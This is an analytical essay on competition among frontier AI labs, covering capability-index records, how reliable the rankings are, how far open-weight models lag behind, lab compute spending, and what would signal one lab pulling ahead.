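The tie in the last row is between Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models share the top of the index.

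The lead passed from one lab to another 11 times, but only three labs held it. OpenAI led on 86 percent of the days between GPT-4 and Fable 5. The lead looks more fragile in The Decoder's count, which has 17 changes since February 2024 and in which each model led for a median of about seven weeks. But that count includes changes between models from the same lab, and in eight of the 17 changes up to Fable 5, OpenAI replaced its own model.

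If there were increasing dominance, with holding the record helping a lab set the next one, each lab's records would come in long runs and the lead would change labs less often than in a random ordering. Of the 18 models that held the record up to Fable 5, 13 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. In a random ordering of these models, the lead would change labs 7.9 times on average. It changed nine times. OpenAI set records more often than its rivals, but there is no sign that setting one made the next more likely. With so few records, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

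### How reliable is the list?

Some leads are too small to trust. Fable 5 took the record by 0.8 points, equal to about three weeks of progress. In the data for another Epoch AI analysis, Fable 5 scores 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, so the lead does not change in June 2026. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds new results, which can change who led months earlier.

Bogaart and her colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28 percent chance that Anthropic already had the better model before it released Fable 5.2. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new statistical method behind these probabilities. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026)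 objects that the results depend on how the calculation treats perfect scores.

Which model leads also depends on the skill tested. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and law, but finds it weak at software engineering. The leader can also change with the index used. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 first and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro second, ahead of Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

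The list also covers only models that outsiders could test. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025. If we count from the announcement, Google's 16-day lead that spring disappears. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but gave it only to selected users. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class made safe for general use, so Anthropic may have been ahead of OpenAI weeks before the table shows it in the lead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to an older model for safety reasons, which could have lowered its score.

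### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024. They raised the record by 6.6 points, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. If a single breakthrough could give a lab a lasting lead, this one was a good candidate.

| Model | Developer | Days after o1-mini | Score | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
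| o1-mini | OpenAI | 0 | 136.6 | Unknown |
| o1 | OpenAI | 96 | 142.7 | 4 × 10²⁵, a speculative estimate |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 139.7 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 131 | 136.2 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | 141.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 200 | 144.6 | Unknown |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | 316 | 144.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek's R1 was the first rival model to match o1-mini, with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for the full o1. By then OpenAI had released o1, which R1 didn't match. Google was the first to pass o1, 104 days after its release. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 still fell just short, and no Chinese model passed o1 until Alibaba's in July, 220 days after o1's release. A lab with little compute could therefore catch up with the first version of the breakthrough quickly but took much longer with the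 second.

OpenAI's lead of 200 days was long by recent standards, but it didn't grow. Google's model was 2 points better than OpenAI's best released model. OpenAI took the lead back 16 days later, too soon for the new model to be a response to Google's. Epoch AI allows about three months for a training run, and OpenAI had announced o3 in December. A lab that comes back quickly may therefore have had a model in reserve rather than worked harder after losing the lead.

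### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind publicly available proprietary ones. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. Lags should be compared at release, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's figures for lag at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

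The lag between open-weight and closed models looks longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the paper was published in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were available.

But the same model can also be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of them it performed about as well as a model from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters. On Raschka's general measure, the lag at that point was about two months.

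The two measures also use different closed models. Raschka leaves out models the public can't use, whereas AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, which wasn't publicly released. This matters a great deal in cybersecurity, because labs restrict the models that are best at attacking software. Such limits may also give followers less to copy. AISI adds that the best closed models made unusually large gains there in the spring of 2026. It estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thinks the gap has broadly held since.

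Estimates of how far open models lag also vary with the method. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, so public results may understate the lag of open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, almost ten months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The same model was three and a half months behind on Epoch AI's index. Comparisons of the gap over time should therefore use a single method. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in an earlier analysis and puts it at four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

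### Compute growth at each lab

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares that rate with OpenAI's, which is about 3x per year. If both rates lasted, Anthropic would close a twofold spending gap in about two and a half years.

OpenAI's plans are still larger. 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛* (The arms race before the IPO), counts at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity in the deals that Anthropic signed over 11 months. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by then. Anthropic has since disclosed that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the total due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*).

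Comparable growth rates for Google, Meta and xAI are harder to find, and training compute is a poor guide to rank. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By these estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower.

The difference between countries is clearer. Bogaart and her colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

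### Did laggards give up?

In the model of a staged race with a finish line, a lab that falls behind cuts its effort. Anthropic was behind for most of the period, yet its compute spending grew faster than OpenAI's. Meta also kept competing after a worse setback. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points below the record in April 2025, and a year later its Muse Spark was 6 points below.

These cases count against models in which a small deficit makes a lab quit. They are weaker evidence against models in which falling behind only makes a lab spend somewhat less, because every lab's spending rose as investors came to expect more from AI, and a lab that was behind might have spent even more if it had been ahead. Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI in revenue by the summer of 2026, so "laggard" describes only its position on the index. The large sums that labs earn before any final prize could have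 kept Anthropic in the race, as stage prizes do in the theory, but so could support from investors or the absence of a finish line.

Elon Musk's xAI may be the closest to a discouraged lab. Grok 4 was 0.6 points below the record in July 2025, but Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points below it in August 2026. Since May 2026, another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, has had a contract to rent servers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and xAI can't train Grok on chips rented to a rival. But xAI continued to release models, and the contract may simply be a profitable use for spare capacity.

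### Did close competition speed up the leader?

The first two years fit the idea that labs innovate to escape competition. OpenAI alone held the top score for almost a year, and during that time its later versions of GPT-4 scored no higher than the first. After Anthropic matched it in February 2024, the top score rose by 10 points in just over six months.

However, OpenAI had probably started work on its reasoning models before Anthropic caught up, so the timing could be a coincidence. The pattern also fails in 2025, when Grok 4 came within a point of OpenAI's best model in July but the record rose only from 147 to 150 between April and early November. Race models of this kind also assume that the labs are equally able, so they can't easily explain why OpenAI led for so much of the period. A race between unequal labs with constant effort and breakthrough rates would explain that more simply.

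### Are the lags steady because followers copy?

Gan's copying equation predicts a roughly constant lag when the leader keeps advancing. Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind even though progress at the frontier has sped up. The o1 case also fits, since rivals soon matched the first version but only a lab with a lot of compute surpassed the second within a few months.

But a follower could show the same lag without copying anything. Epoch AI weakly guesses that Chinese models haven't fallen further behind because the compute gap hasn't changed much. No halt by the leaders or sharp change in that gap has yet shown whether copying or compute explains the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place in October is harder to explain either way, though it was on one index and for a short time.

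### Is research automation widening the lead?

If using AI to do AI research favored the leader, rivals would take longer to match each successive record. We can use Epoch AI's September data to measure the time from each record-setting model to the first model from another lab that scored at least as high.

| Year of the record | Records | Median wait for a rival | Shortest and longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
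| 2023 | 1 | 352 days | 352 days |
| 2024 | 6 | 78 days | 38 to 130 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 103 days | 16 to 216 days |
| January–April 2026 | 3 | 96 days | 47 to 112 days |

Since 2024 the typical wait has been about three months, with no clear trend. Small errors in scores can change individual waits a lot. The longest wait, 216 days for o3, would have been 84 days if Grok 4 had scored 0.2 points higher. Fable 5 isn't in the table because no rival had matched it by September, but Astra matched it within 12 to 20 weeks.

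Some evidence suggests that automation is speeding up the whole field. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, though this measures how much they use AI rather than how much it helps. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about 6 points above the trend, at the very top of Epoch AI's 90 percent forecast range, but OpenAI roughly matched it within about a week. That is consistent with either equally fast automation at the two labs or quick leaks from the leader. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether automation caused the jump at all.

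### Do releases come in clusters?

Labs often seem to release models in response to one another. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. A lab with a finished model in reserve can release it to limit how long a rival appears to be ahead.

Labs now release so many models that some release dates will coincide by chance. In the year to August 13, 2026, Epoch AI's data contain 36 release dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Eleven pairs of dates from different labs fall within three days of each other, compared with 9.6 expected if each lab chose its dates at random. Three pairs fall on the same day, compared with 1.4 expected. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, so clustered releases are weak evidence that labs race hardest when they are level.

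### What would signal a break?

If one lab were running away with the race, its rivals should take longer and longer to match its models. One long lead wouldn't be enough evidence, since GPT-4 led for almost a year and then lost its lead. I would take the possibility more seriously if three successive generations from one lab each went unmatched for longer than the one before, and the third beat the longest lead since 2024, which is seven months. The evidence would be stronger still if that lab's scores rose above the trend and its rivals' scores didn't.

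A discouraged lab would cut its compute spending, or let it grow much more slowly, while the leader kept expanding. If all the labs cut back together, a shortage of money would be a better explanation. Long contracts could hide discouragement for years, because a lab that has promised to buy chips until 2030 may have to keep paying for them after it wants to quit. Cancelled contracts and computing power leased to rivals would be earlier signs. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice.

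The lag at release is the figure to watch for open-weight models. If it rose from two or three months to six, then nine, over successive leading models, followers would be losing ground. A sharp fall in copying or a widening compute gap could cause this. Data on how much compute followers were using would help to distinguish between the two.

All these signs depend on models that outsiders can test. A lab that used its best model for its own research and released only weaker ones could extend its real lead while the public gap stayed at three months. OpenAI waited almost four months after announcing o3 to release it. If the leader's delays got longer, a steady public gap would no longer be reassuring, and evaluators would need access to the labs' unreleased models to find out who was ahead.
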